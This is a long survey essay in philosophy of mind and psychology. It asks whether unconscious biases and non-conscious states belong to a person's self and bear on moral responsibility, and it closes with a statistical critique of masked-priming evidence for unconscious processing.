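If people can be wrong about what they care about, they will often be wrong about why they act. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2016) draws on psychology and accepts that such mistakes are routine. Most philosophers have thought that responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness, but if so, these mistakes would leave very little responsible agency. Doris therefore drops the requirement. He thinks people exercise agency when they realise their values in how they live, and that they manage this largely by talking to one another, despite not knowing themselves very well.

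This could work for Frank. Suppose his colleagues ask why he rejected a female candidate, and he says that her evidence of past results was thin. This explanation may be false, but he has now told them that he cares about such evidence, and they will expect him to ask the next male candidate for it. Through a series of such conversations, Frank could become a fairer employer without ever finding out what had been influencing him. This only works if he already values fairness, so Doris still needs a way to tell what people value from what they say they value. Sripada's four effects would be one way.

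King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, argue against Levy's claim that only conscious information can be checked against a person's values. They agree that being unaware often excuses people, but deny that it always does. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday feels guilty and apologises, and this seems reasonable.

Proponents of this view explain the acquittal of Kenneth Parks, the sleepwalker, without appealing to whether he was conscious. In brain studies of sleepwalking, movement areas are active while the regions for decision-making and most of those for evaluation are shut down. So Parks's actions probably bypassed everything he valued. Other non-conscious processes need not bypass a person's values.

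The allocation of attention apparently does involve a person's values. According to King and Carruthers, a network in the brain monitors sights, sounds and memories that the person is not attending to and evaluates them against her goals and values. Anything important enough gets her attention and becomes conscious. This is why people at a noisy party notice when someone across the room says their name.

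King and Carruthers apply this to an example of Levy's. A woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy thinks that her knowledge of the date guides her choice of necklace but is not available to her as a person, so she is not responsible for forgetting. King and Carruthers suggest that the date on the calendar may have activated the memory, which then lost the competition for her attention because the anniversary did not matter enough to her just then. Her husband could reasonably say that she doesn't care enough about their anniversary. He might forgive her if urgent work had occupied her, but not if her fantasy football team had.

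They call one implication of the same reasoning unsettling. Parents sometimes forget a child in a hot car and are devastated afterwards. If the thought of the child in danger competed with thoughts of a meeting and lost, then the parent's concern fell short in those circumstances. They add that we seldom know whether the thought competed at all. This limits how much anyone can infer from forgetting, since a missed anniversary could mean either that the memory lost the competition or that it never entered it. Tiredness and distraction presumably affect the outcome too.

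Still, the model weakens Levy's argument. If it is right, non-conscious information is checked against what the person values, only less thoroughly. King and Carruthers say conscious reflection brings in a wider range of attitudes. A recruiter who rejects a black candidate because he "doesn't feel right for the job" might have thought of fairness if she had paused. They think she is to blame, but less so than someone who decides after reflection that he doesn't want black people in the company.

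### Are any beliefs conscious?

Peter Carruthers has defended a much stronger claim in his own work, that only sensory states such as sights, sounds and mental images are conscious. Frankish summarises it in *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*. On this view, what people call conscious thinking is mostly inner speech, the imagined sound of sentences. A sentence running through someone's head is no more a belief than a sentence he reads aloud. It affects what he does only indirectly, by prompting non-conscious beliefs and desires. He learns what he believes by interpreting himself, quickly and fallibly. Carruthers says much the same of decisions. A person may hear himself say inwardly "I'll take the job", but the decision itself is not conscious.

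If Carruthers is right, a self made up only of conscious states would contain sensations, images and snatches of inner speech, but no convictions or intentions. Frank's belief in equality would be as non-conscious as his bias, so consciousness could not be what makes the belief, but not the bias, part of his self.

The argument has less force against the more careful versions of the rival view. Frankfurt does not require desires to be conscious, and Watson's values are what a person would state under good conditions, whether or not he is thinking of them. Levy could say that when Frank tells himself that women are equally able, the rest of his mind gets the chance to respond to that content, which is all Levy's view requires. Carruthers's claim is also controversial. Many philosophers believe that conscious thought can occur without any sensory form, as when someone sees the point of an argument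 before finding words for it. But even if Carruthers is wrong, the belief that oranges are not green supports the milder conclusion that a self without the beliefs a person is not currently thinking about would contain very little.

Frankish applies the claim to Jo, who sincerely says that black people are as trustworthy as white people but regularly acts as if they were not. She has to choose between two recommended builders, Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black. She wants the more trustworthy one, and she leans towards Peter because she non-consciously believes that he is. But she has also made a commitment by telling herself that race makes no difference, and she wants to keep her commitments. If that desire is stronger than her desire for the more trustworthy builder, she will choose impartially, for example by tossing a coin. Frankish calls such commitments principles and the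 desire to keep them willpower. He predicts that reminding people like Jo of their reasons, or of the value of integrity, would reduce their bias, and that encouraging them to trust their gut would increase it.

So on this view, Jo's better side is as hidden from her as her bias. Her egalitarianism may be very deep if keeping her word to herself matters to her in everything she does, even though it is not a belief about black people.

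### A skill, a bias and an intrusive thought

Three cases show how the integration test works. An experienced pianist plays a fast passage without knowing what each finger is doing, and she may stumble if she tries to watch them. She has arranged much of her life around music, and none of her important beliefs or desires conflict with it, so her playing scores well on both of Arpaly and Schroeder's measures.

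Sripada has a simpler example of how a care can shape a habit. Yuko, newly arrived in the Midwest, happens to smile at a stranger, who beams back. She cares about other people's happiness, so this pleases her, and the pleasure strengthens the habit until she smiles at everyone, perhaps without realising it. Similarly, the pianist's love of a well-shaped phrase reinforced some movements over others during years of practice, so the way she shapes a phrase expresses what she cares about. The exact angle of her wrist hardly expresses this except as part of the whole performance, and there is no sharp boundary between the details that express her cares and those that are merely mechanical.

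If she had instead learned under pressure from her parents and now hated the piano, the skill would no longer fit with what she wants, so it would score much lower on integration. But she would play just as well, and the ability would be no less hers. Integration seems to measure how far a skill expresses a person, which is different from whether the person has it.

Frank's bias is a harder case. It affects both how he takes criticism and whom he hires, which suggests some depth. It also conflicts with his belief in equality and his pride in being fair. If that belief and pride are deep, Arpaly and Schroeder should say that the bias is his to a limited degree, but if he mostly likes to be thought fair, it is his to a much greater degree. We would learn more about which is true by watching what he does when being fair means giving up something he wants than by asking him.

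The answer also depends on what kind of state the bias is. King and Carruthers say it may be a low-level association, for instance between women and a faint unease, or an ordinary belief that other attitudes keep him from voicing. Carruthers thinks stereotypes are generalisations like "mosquitoes bite", which people accept although only the females do. He thinks people hesitate to say "women aren't leaders" because they also believe in treating people as individuals. In support of this, the gap between what people say and what indirect tests find shrinks when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else. A belief can clearly be part of the whole self. An association is a weaker candidate, though King and Carruthers point out that even a flash of dislike is a kind of evaluation, and that a hiring decision involves far more than one association.

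On Sripada's account, the bias itself is probably not part of Frank's deep self, since he would presumably be relieved to take a pill that removed it. His hiring might still express a sexist care, such as a wish to keep women from having authority over him. But he may, like Jo, only want the best person for the job and have a false belief about who that is. In that case his decision expresses a decent care, and the sexism lies in a belief, which Sripada does not count as part of the deep self. This is a reason to prefer Arpaly and Schroeder's version, because what someone believes about women seems to be part of who he is.

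The last case is an intrusive thought. A mother carrying her baby past an open window suddenly pictures herself throwing him out, and is horrified. The picture is vividly conscious, unlike Frank's bias or the pianist's finger movements, yet it is the least plausible of the three as part of a person's self. It supports nothing else in her mind and conflicts with what she cares about most. Sripada says something similar about a woman who is terrified of house spiders even though she knows they are harmless. The sight of a spider triggers her fear directly, without involving her concern for her safety.

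The picture may keep coming back because the mother loves her baby and the picture alarms her so much. The case is like Jimmy's aspirin, because her love helps to cause the thought but does not favour what it depicts. Her horror, however, does express her love.

It is less clear whether other unwanted thoughts belong to the self. A man pictures his brother's business failing and is ashamed of himself. If he also looks up the company's accounts late at night and feels flat when his brother has good news, the thought expresses an envy that is part of him. If he only occasionally feels slight satisfaction, the thought is his to a slight degree. His shame doesn't show whether the thought is part of him, since he would feel it either way.

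### Does the view let in too much?

Critics worry that once the self includes what people are unaware of, there is no good way to limit what else it includes. King and Carruthers report that Levy thinks a person is no more responsible for how parts of her visual system operate than for her digestion. Digestion might seem to count as part of the self too, since it matters to a person and does not conflict with her values. But depth and conflict are measures of beliefs and desires, and digestion, like the workings of Frank's liver, is not mental. This reply succeeds, though it means that integration cannot be the only test of what belongs to the self.

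Early vision is a better example for the critic, because it does represent things, such as edges and distances. Defenders of the view can reply that its results do not depend on what the person believes or wants. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer. Her cares do not affect how long the lines look, so in Sripada's terms the result does not express them. This reply works for early vision but not for everything that happens before awareness. If attention depends on what people value, then what they notice and fail to notice can reflect on them. The boundary falls somewhere between detecting an edge and noticing that a friend is upset, and it is probably gradual.

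The unwilling addict is also a problem for Sripada's view. Like most people, he cares about pleasure, so taking a drug that gives him pleasure would seem to express his deep self. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and his relationships far above such pleasures, and that this ranking shows the act is not his. But the flirting wife presumably ranks her marriage far above a colleague's admiration, and Sripada counts her flirting as fully hers. He could say that she was able to resist and the addict was not, but he denies that responsibility depends on being able to do otherwise. Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid the problem by saying that both desires are partly the person's own, and that the addict's craving has far less support from the rest of him than its strength would suggest.

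Implanted desires are the hardest case for this view. The heiress Patty Hearst helped to rob a bank after a radical group kidnapped and indoctrinated her. Sripada suggests that she acted from attitudes her captors had drilled into her, not from her deep self. That is plausible if the indoctrination left what she had always cared about largely intact. But he defines cares by what they do, not by where they came from. If the indoctrination had made her love the cause, grieve at its defeats and dread losing her faith in it, then by his definition she would have cared about it.

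Zhang (2023), in *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think*, adds that people are to blame for what they do only if they are responsible for their deep selves. This requires that they had the opportunity to develop and use the ability to shape themselves, for example by examining their values and pursuing new ones. Someone indoctrinated from childhood never had this opportunity and is less to blame. This is a sensible condition on blame, but the implanted values are still part of the self, since Zhang describes such a person as acting from a deep self that she is not responsible for.

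Defenders would do better to accept that implanted desires can become a person's own. If a surgeon gave Frank a passion for gambling overnight, it would clash with his savings plans and his feelings for his family, and nothing else in him would depend on it. But if his friendships, habits and opinions had developed around it over twenty years, it would be strange to say that the passion was not part of him. People don't choose the first things they love either, but come to love them more slowly through their upbringing.

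This does not help if the surgeon replaces all of Frank's beliefs and cares at once with a new set that fit together perfectly. The new states would be fully integrated immediately, but many people would say that Frank was gone and someone else had taken his place. Depth and conflict depend only on how a person's states fit together now, so they cannot show that the states were replaced. A defender could require that states develop from the person's earlier ones in some suitable way. That would exclude the states the surgeon put in, but probably not Frank's bias, which developed in much the same way as his belief in equality.

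## The view that there is little or no unconscious mind to include

Most philosophers who debate whether Frank's bias is his own assume that he has a hidden attitude. Some psychologists doubt this. If they are right, no hidden belief about women causes his distrust of his female colleagues, and nobody has to decide whether such a belief is part of him.

### Chater's improvising mind

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater defends the most radical version of this view in his book *The Mind Is Flat*. He starts with Tolstoy's character Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Readers can discuss whether she thought her son would be better off without her, but because she is fictional, there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater then imagines that Anna was real and survived. If a doctor asked about her motives, she would answer as fluently as Tolstoy's readers do, and Chater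 thinks she might be inventing her answers just as they do. In his view, inner beliefs and desires have never guided anyone, any more than evil spirits have. Reviewing the book, Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) summarise his thesis as the claim that we struggle to see into the depths of our minds because those depths don't exist, not because they are murky.

People are still fairly consistent, and Chater explains this by precedent. The brain keeps traces of earlier momentary thoughts and makes each new thought fit them as well as it can, much as a judge decides a new case by reinterpreting old ones. We are conscious of the result but never of how the brain reached it. For example, someone may see a passing expression as condescending without being able to say why.

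Chater accepts that the brain does a great deal unconsciously. In the Nautilus interview *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* (2018), he says this activity completely determines our conscious thoughts. But he denies that it consists of thoughts. He objects to comparing the mind to an iceberg because the hidden part of an iceberg is made of the same stuff as the tip. He thinks that if we understood how billions of neurons recognise a face, the process would look no more like conscious thought than the workings of the liver do.

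Chater draws some of his evidence from studies of choice blindness, in which people readily explain choices they did not make. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he concludes from such studies that we have no stable beliefs and desires to observe. In the Nautilus interview, he adds that people often contradict themselves when asked the same question in slightly different words.

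This evidence shows that people make up explanations, but it does not by itself show that they had no underlying motive. A man can really prefer one face to another without knowing why, so any reason he gives is invented. Although some answers change with the wording of the question, others, such as whether oranges are green, do not.

The cognitive scientist Jim Davies replied to Chater in *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (Nautilus, 2018). In one of Chater's experiments, people named as many foods as they could. Davies imagines someone who comes up with "eggplant" after two minutes, and argues that this person believed all along that eggplant is a food. Even if, as Chater could say, there was only a memory trace from which the brain constructed the thought when it was needed, that trace carried the information that eggplant is a food, and the person could use that information in speaking,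 shopping or cooking. Having information available in this way is most of what people mean by believing something without thinking about it.

Davies also describes Pat, who is planning dinner as she drives home. At a red light she pulls into the right-hand lane because a car in the other lane is signalling left and would hold her up. Davies thinks Pat works this out unconsciously. This example is less convincing, because Pat may have learned over the years to avoid lanes where a car is signalling, without inferring anything.

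According to Davies, Chater reaches his conclusion by choosing a convenient definition of "thought". Chater insists that the disagreement is about facts, and it partly is, because brain research could show whether stored traces have anything in common with conscious thoughts. But research alone cannot settle whether a trace that functions as a belief is a belief, because that also depends on what makes a state mental.

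Even if Chater is right, Frank cannot easily disown his bias. He has often reacted to women's work with doubt, and his brain makes each new reaction fit the earlier ones. This pattern is a lasting fact about how he treats people, so his colleagues could reasonably call it his. His belief in equality has no better claim to be part of him, since on Chater's view he improvises that too. Peter Carruthers agrees with Chater that the stream of consciousness contains no beliefs, but he infers that beliefs must be non-conscious, whereas Chater infers that we have none.

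### Why a report may be missing

In *Open Minded* (2023), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks make the more limited claim that the unconscious plays only a small part in decisions. They say that much of the evidence for its influence, including many well-known priming results, does not replicate, and that processes people can report explain the rest.

In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of the book, the philosopher Aliya Dewey picks out three reasons it gives why people might not report a process they could have reported. The question may be too vague, as Newell and Shanks think it is in experiments on when people decide to move. The person may be cautious about answering. For example, a blindsight patient who says "nothing" may have a faint impression that he does not consider worth calling sight. Or the person may have known the answer briefly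 and then forgotten or distorted it, which is how Newell and Shanks explain some confabulation. The missing report does not show that the process was unconscious in any of these cases.

The same approach appears in an earlier review of the research by Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, which sets four conditions for a good test of awareness:

- It should be reliable, so that a wish to please the experimenter, for example, does not affect the answers.
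- It should be relevant, which means asking only about information that actually bears on the behaviour.
- It should be immediate, taking place during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards.
- It should be sensitive, giving people the same cues for reporting what they know as they had when they used it.

A study of family doctors shows that how much people seem to know about their own decisions can depend on how they are asked. Harries and colleagues asked the doctors whether they would prescribe a drug, such as one that lowers cholesterol, to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 pieces of information, such as age and blood pressure. From the decisions, the researchers calculated how much weight each doctor had given to each piece. People are usually bad at stating such weights. In a study of 13 stockbrokers, for instance, the correlation between stated and calculated weights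 was only 0.34. But ten months later, Harries and colleagues showed each doctor 12 bar charts of calculated weights, including the doctor's own, and asked them to pick the three that looked most like their own. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance.

So they knew something about their own judgement that asking them to rate each item would probably not have revealed. But they also failed to pick their own chart about half the time. Newell and Shanks report that in similar studies the calculated weights nearly always predicted people's later judgements better than the weights people stated, which suggests that people could not put everything they were doing into words.

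The condition of relevance matters for the artificial grammars mentioned earlier, whose rules volunteers could not describe. Newell and Shanks argue that the volunteers may never have used those rules. They may have judged each new string by its similarity to strings they had already seen, in which case asking them about the rules would not reveal what they had relied on.

Newell and Shanks apply the same condition to past causes. Suppose a man orders spinach because he thinks it is healthy, and he thinks so because his mother once told him it was full of iron. He has forgotten the conversation, but he can still give his reason for ordering. They think it is wrong to call this an unconscious influence, because he can report the belief he is now acting on.

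One could try to treat Frank in the same way. He thinks his colleague's evidence is thin and can say so, and the stereotypes he grew up with are like the forgotten conversation. But her being a woman affects how he reads her report today, so it might be better to ask him whether he would find the same evidence thin if a man had presented it. If he were asked immediately, had no reason to hide the answer, and still could not detect the influence, it would count as unconscious by Newell and Shanks's own standard.

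In a commentary on the earlier review, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2014) call its perspective dated and say it rests on a biased sample of the literature, at least in the areas they know.

### Dewey's objections

Dewey finds the three explanations for missing reports surprisingly effective, and agrees that nobody should call a process unconscious until people have failed to report it under favourable conditions. Her main complaint is that Newell and Shanks never say what would make an unconscious process mental. They need to, because they define an unconscious process as a mental process that the person cannot report. The word "mental" is there to exclude processes such as the firing of individual neurons, which nobody can report but which it would be trivial to call unconscious. Without an account of "mental", it is unclear which view their evidence is supposed to refute.

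Dewey also thinks that their method unfairly favours the sceptic. Suppose an experimenter asks Frank ten careful questions and he reports no influence each time. A sceptic can always say that an eleventh question might have prompted him to report one, so his answers don't establish that he was unaware. But if Frank answers the eleventh with "Yes, I suppose I read it less charitably because she's a woman", that one report refutes the claim.

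Language also gives the sceptic an advantage, because an experimenter can use words to direct someone's attention to a particular reportable thought. Researchers who study unreportable processes must use indirect measures and then show that different measures pick out the same process. Evidence for these processes will therefore be harder to find even if they are common, and Dewey says that Newell and Shanks end up treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the processes don't exist.

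The imbalance may be smaller than this suggests, because an accurate report does not always show awareness. Frank may have read about implicit bias and guessed that it applies to him. To use his answer as evidence against unawareness, the sceptic would also have to show that it draws on something that an observer with the same general knowledge lacks, which is difficult.

Dewey leaves open another problem, which blindsight raises. If brain damage has made favourable conditions for reporting impossible, we cannot use the requirement to classify what the patient sees as either conscious or unconscious.

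### Searle's connection principle

The philosopher John Searle proposed the kind of criterion that Newell and Shanks lack. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argues that an unconscious state represents something in the way that minds do only if it could in principle become conscious. He calls this the connection principle.

Searle first distinguishes having a desire from merely behaving as if one had it. People who call a dry lawn thirsty do not mean it literally. A real desire represents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same thing. Searle thinks that no description of the man's neurons or behaviour fully captures this difference. But while the man's desire is unconscious, there is nothing there except neurons. Searle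 concludes that we can call it a desire for water only because it can cause a conscious one. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, describes unconscious states on this account as "derivatively mental".

If the principle is right, much of what cognitive scientists study is not part of the mind. When they say that the visual system follows unconscious rules, they are describing something that no one could become conscious of. Searle thinks these theories are better understood as speculation about how the brain works. He compares this reinterpretation to Darwin's effect on biology. Before Darwin, people explained a useful trait by its purpose. Afterwards, they could say that a physical mechanism produces the trait, which helps the organism survive. Similarly, neurons could produce an orderly pattern of behaviour without following any rule that describes it.

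Critics have had difficulty with the phrase "in principle". Searle allows that something may block a desire from ever becoming conscious in one person, and he still counts it as a desire because the same brain state is conscious in other people. But we can imagine people with the same brain states as ours who are conscious of applying the rule for ordering adjectives that makes us say "cute old purple house". By Searle's reasoning, the rule would be mental in us too, with something merely blocking our awareness of it. One could argue similarly about almost any process he wants to exclude.

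Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that no version of the connection principle so far is both plausible and controversial. One version is that only creatures capable of consciousness can have mental representations. This is plausible, but cognitive scientists can accept it, since the people they study are conscious. Kriegel also separates this version from the claim that each unconscious state is potentially conscious. Another version of the principle is that someone must be able to have a conscious thought with the same content as the unconscious state. This excludes very little, since linguists have conscious thoughts about rules of grammar all the time.

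That leaves the claim that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore test it on the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People can often guess the word's first letter and number of syllables. On one standard theory, the brain's representation of the word is active, but not active enough to reach consciousness. Once it is active enough, it has very different effects, and the person can suddenly say the word. Fodor and Lepore hold that a mental state's kind depends partly on its effects. So the unconscious state may be of a different kind from the conscious one, in which case it could not itself have been conscious.

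They admit that this objection is technical. For most purposes, we can probably call a memory potentially conscious without deciding whether the remembering is the same state as the memory. A more serious difficulty is that unconscious states are supposed to cause things, and Prata argues in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* that Searle's account is incompatible with this. If a desire has no aspectual shape while it is unconscious, then a brain state sends the man to the kitchen, and the fact that it is a desire for water seems to contribute nothing. Similarly, we could not explain Frank's hiring by how his bias represents women, even though we supposed that he had a bias in order to explain it that way.

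### Otto's notebook

Another approach is to ask what a state does, whether or not it could become conscious. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment and remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries.

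We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her. It is always available, he trusts it automatically, and together with his wish to see the exhibition, it leads him to the right street. If this role is what makes Inga's memory a belief, then Otto has the belief too, and part of it is in his notebook.

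Such a criterion allows for unconscious beliefs. But if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it is hard to see why his phone, the public library or a wife with a good memory should not be. Clark and Chalmers require that the source be a constant part of his life, easy to consult and automatically trusted. They also suggest that he must have consciously endorsed the information at some point, though they are unsure about this. That last condition would exclude most of the library, but also Frank's bias, which he has never endorsed, and many ordinary beliefs that people pick up without noticing.

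Krickel describes a dilemma for anyone who defines mental states by their role. If the definition is strict, no unconscious state will qualify, because conscious states do more. For example, a person who consciously sees a line can report it and give it as her reason for what she does next. If the definition is loose, such as "has a cause and can influence behaviour", it will include hormones and tiredness.

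### Krickel's proposal

Krickel tries to find the right middle ground by asking why scientists call any unconscious process mental. They observe some behaviour, find that the person is not conscious of a mental cause for it, and infer an unconscious one. Her idea is that this explains something only if the unconscious cause works like the conscious one would have. She therefore counts an unconscious process as mental if it shares with a conscious counterpart some of the parts that explain the behaviour. She calls these parts difference-makers, and proposes to find them in three steps:

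1. Compare the mechanism that produces the behaviour unconsciously with the most similar mechanism that does not produce it, and list the differences.
2. Do the same for the mechanism that produces this type of behaviour consciously.
3. Compare the lists. If they overlap, the unconscious process is mental.

In one experiment that Krickel uses as an example, a bright pattern shown to one eye kept people from noticing a picture of a nude shown to the other. They then had to judge the orientation of a small striped patch. Men were more accurate when the patch appeared where a female nude had been, and less accurate where a male nude had been. The hidden picture had apparently shifted their attention. Krickel cites evidence that such shifts depend on activity in early visual cortex, whether or not the person consciously sees the picture. She concludes that the men's unconscious seeing was mental.

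She applies the test to hiring too. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, seems to contribute to discrimination both by openly prejudiced people and by people with an implicit bias. If so, Frank's bias is mental, assuming it is unconscious in the first place. But the amygdala responds to many things that people find threatening, new or important, so its activity alone is weak evidence that Frank and an open sexist share an attitude to women.

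The wider problem is that one shared difference-maker is enough to pass the test. The same nerve closes the eyelid whether people blink deliberately or by reflex when something flies at their eyes, and without its activity they would not blink. By Krickel's steps, the reflex would therefore be mental. She could avoid this by requiring the shared part to belong to the perceiving, evaluating or deciding, and not just to the movement, but she would need a way to identify those parts.

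The test is too strict in other ways. Krickel suggests that memory for skills may not be mental, because it relies on different brain structures from the memory for facts that people can consciously recall. A pianist's trained way of shaping a phrase would then not be part of her mind, even if it expressed her love of music. Perhaps a skill can express a person without being mental, but the right conscious counterpart to her practised playing is probably the careful, attentive playing by which she learned, rather than the recall of a fact.

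### The criteria applied

Three cases help test the criteria. The first is the dormant memory that eggplant is a food. The second is an edge detector, a group of cells in early vision that responds to boundaries between light and dark. The third is a woman's non-conscious goal of winning her father's approval. She chooses her career, clothes and dinner-table stories to win it, but sincerely believes that she is ambitious for her own sake.

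| | Could become conscious | Plays the right role | Shares difference-makers with a conscious counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dormant memory** | Mental | Mental | Probably mental, once it affects behaviour |
| **Edge detector** | Not mental | Mental only if the role is very loose | Not mental by itself |
| **Non-conscious goal** | Mental if the same brain state could be conscious, in her or in other people | Mental if it guides her as a conscious goal would | Mental if the brain mechanisms overlap |

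The dormant memory does well on the criteria, which is a problem for Chater's claim that there are no stored beliefs. Only Krickel's test gives an unclear result, because it compares ways of producing behaviour and a dormant memory is not affecting anything.

Being about something is not enough to make a state mental, as the edge detector shows. Its activity represents an edge, but Krickel points out that everyone agrees we are unaware of such processing, so calling it mental would make the existence of an unconscious mind a truism. Her test can still use the detector as evidence, because unconscious seeing may be mental in virtue of sharing it with conscious seeing. Similarly, two journeys may both be train journeys because they use the same kind of engine, though an engine is not a journey.

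The criteria can give different answers about whether the woman has the goal. Suppose she could never recognise it, however carefully a friend or a therapist asked. Searle could still call it a goal if the same brain state is a conscious wish for approval in other people. But if that state could not become conscious in anyone, he would have to say that it was not a goal, even if she changed her plans whenever her father's opinions changed and lost interest in her career when he died. Her behaviour would then be much better evidence of a goal than whether anyone could become conscious of it. But we have only stipulated that her behaviour follows her father's opinions so closely. Newell and Shanks would ask for evidence that any real person's does, and for proof that the person could not have told us why.

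## How much the mind does without awareness

Psychologists agree that the brain does a great deal without the person's awareness, but they disagree about how sophisticated this processing is. If it is mostly limited to detecting edges, judging distances and controlling practised movements, there is little that could count as an unconscious self. If it also includes understanding words, weighing options and drawing conclusions, people are unaware of much of their own judgement.

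### Masked stimuli

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people respond to something they apparently did not see. The most common technique is masking, in which the experimenter flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and shows a meaningless pattern in the same place just before it, just after it, or both. People could read the word if it appeared alone, but the pattern keeps most of them from noticing it.

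*Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. Participants saw a number word, the "prime", hidden between two strings of random letters, and then a number in plain view. They had to say as quickly as possible whether the visible number was larger or smaller than five. They answered faster when the prime was on the same side of five as the visible number.

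Experiments like this use two tasks. In the direct task, people answer a question about the hidden stimulus, such as whether the prime was larger or smaller than five. The indirect task measures the stimulus's effect on something else, such as people's brain activity or how fast they respond to the visible number. When answers on the direct task do not differ significantly from chance but the indirect task shows a significant effect, researchers have usually concluded that people processed the stimulus unconsciously.

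### Two tests without a comparison

This reasoning has a statistical flaw. To see it, we need a measure psychologists call sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well someone can tell two stimuli apart, after removing the effect of any general preference for one answer. The standard model assumes that each stimulus produces an internal signal that varies from trial to trial, and d′ is the distance between the two average signals in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the person can only guess. An observer who favours neither answer is right 69 per cent of the time at a d′ of 1, but only 52 per cent at 0.1.

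Although reaction times can't be scored as right or wrong, we can put them on the same d′ scale by using each one to guess which kind of prime came before it. If one kind of prime makes people 10 milliseconds faster, and single responses have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, d′ is 0.1.

Now suppose that sensitivity to the primes is 0.1 in both tasks, so that people's reaction times carry no more information about the primes than their direct answers do. The experimenter collects 800 trials in the direct task and 8,000 in the indirect task. If we ignore differences between people, the test of whether a success rate p is better than chance over N trials is

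z = (p − 0.5) × 2√N

and researchers call a result significant when z is above about 2. With 800 trials, z is about 1.1, which is not significant. With 8,000 trials, it is about 3.6, which clearly is. The experimenter would report that people could not see the primes but that the primes affected them, when the two tasks differed only in their number of trials.

Real studies have this kind of imbalance. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies that used, on average, about 82 trials in the direct task and 335 in the indirect task. If ten participants each did that many trials, and d′ were 0.1 in both tasks, z would be 1.1 for the direct task and 2.3 for the indirect one.

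The mistake is to test each task for significance and never compare the two results, because sensitivity can be above zero when a result is non-significant and low when a result is significant. Researchers need to show that sensitivity is higher in the indirect task than in the direct one, which *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) named an "indirect task advantage". Its example is a 2014 study by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, who concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Their participants were poor at saying who was lying, while an indirect priming task showed a clear effect. But that effect could have appeared even if sensitivity was just as poor in the priming task.

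### Comparing the two tasks directly

In *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for 16 brain-imaging studies that had claimed to find unconscious visual processing. They used the published statistics to estimate the sensitivity of the brain measures, allowing for the number of participants and trials.

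In one of these studies, 43 people each saw 200 masked pictures of faces and houses. When they had to say which they had seen, their d′ was 0.02. Activity in a region of the visual cortex that responds to objects distinguished the pictures with a d′ of about 0.08, which is significantly above zero. But the difference between the two d′ values is only 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so it could easily be noise.

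The 16 studies contained 80 experimental conditions. Streicher and colleagues found an indirect task advantage in eight of them, a direct task advantage in two, and no significant difference in the other 70. Chance would produce about two significant differences in each direction, so eight is more than expected. But all eight came from three studies, and in the condition with the largest advantage, only five people had done the direct task. The comparison also favoured the brain measures in several ways. In some studies, for example, researchers finished all the trials before training computer programs to classify the brain activity, whereas participants had to answer as they went along.

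Here too, seventy non-significant results do not show that the brain held no extra information, especially when the direct tasks had few trials. Streicher and colleagues reply that if the comparison is too weak to find an advantage, the original evidence for one was also weaker than it looked. Stockart and colleagues raise the possibility that turning reaction times into yes-or-no guesses discards information and hides a real advantage. So these studies mostly failed to establish unconscious processing, but it may still have occurred.

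### From words to inferences

If masked words do have unconscious effects, we can ask how much people are able to do with them. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, varied the difficulty of a decision while keeping the masking the same. Forty Polish speakers made 20 decisions at each of three levels:

- **Simple.** Participants knew they were about to learn that Edward was clever or that he was stupid. They saw "Edward is" and then a masked word, and had to say whether they would advise a friend to hire him.
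- **With context.** They first read, for example, that Mary wanted to hire a physicist. The masked word was John's profession, either physicist or accountant, so the right answer depended on the story.
- **With inference.** Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so participants also had to use the fact that physicists have one.

Participants were right 58 per cent of the time on the simple decisions, 54 per cent with context and 52 per cent with inference, which was not reliably above chance. When the final word was clearly visible, they were right 94 per cent of the time. In a separate test of awareness, they scored 51 per cent when judging whether a masked string was a real word or an invented one.

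The researchers compared each score with chance but did not compare the decision scores with the awareness scores. The published averages and spreads allow a rough comparison if we treat the scores as independent. Scores were about seven percentage points higher on the simple decisions than on the awareness test, a difference of roughly three standard errors. Scores on the decisions with context were three points higher than on the awareness test, which is less than two standard errors. So there is fair evidence of an indirect task advantage for the simple decisions, but only slight evidence of one for the decisions with context.

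The tasks tested different things, however. Remiszewski and colleagues used the word test because they argue that nobody can consciously grasp a word's meaning without recognising it as a word. But a participant choosing between "clever" and "stupid" might need to glimpse only one letter. Participants also knew both options in advance in the awareness test, so a glimpse should have helped them there too.

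The successful decisions may also have required little understanding. A masked "clever" might produce a faint positive reaction that makes people more likely to answer yes. In the condition with context, the right answer was yes whenever the masked profession matched the one in the story, so a vague sense of having just seen the same word might have been enough. Similarly, participants in the 1998 number experiment may have learned to associate particular numbers with particular responses without processing the numbers' size.

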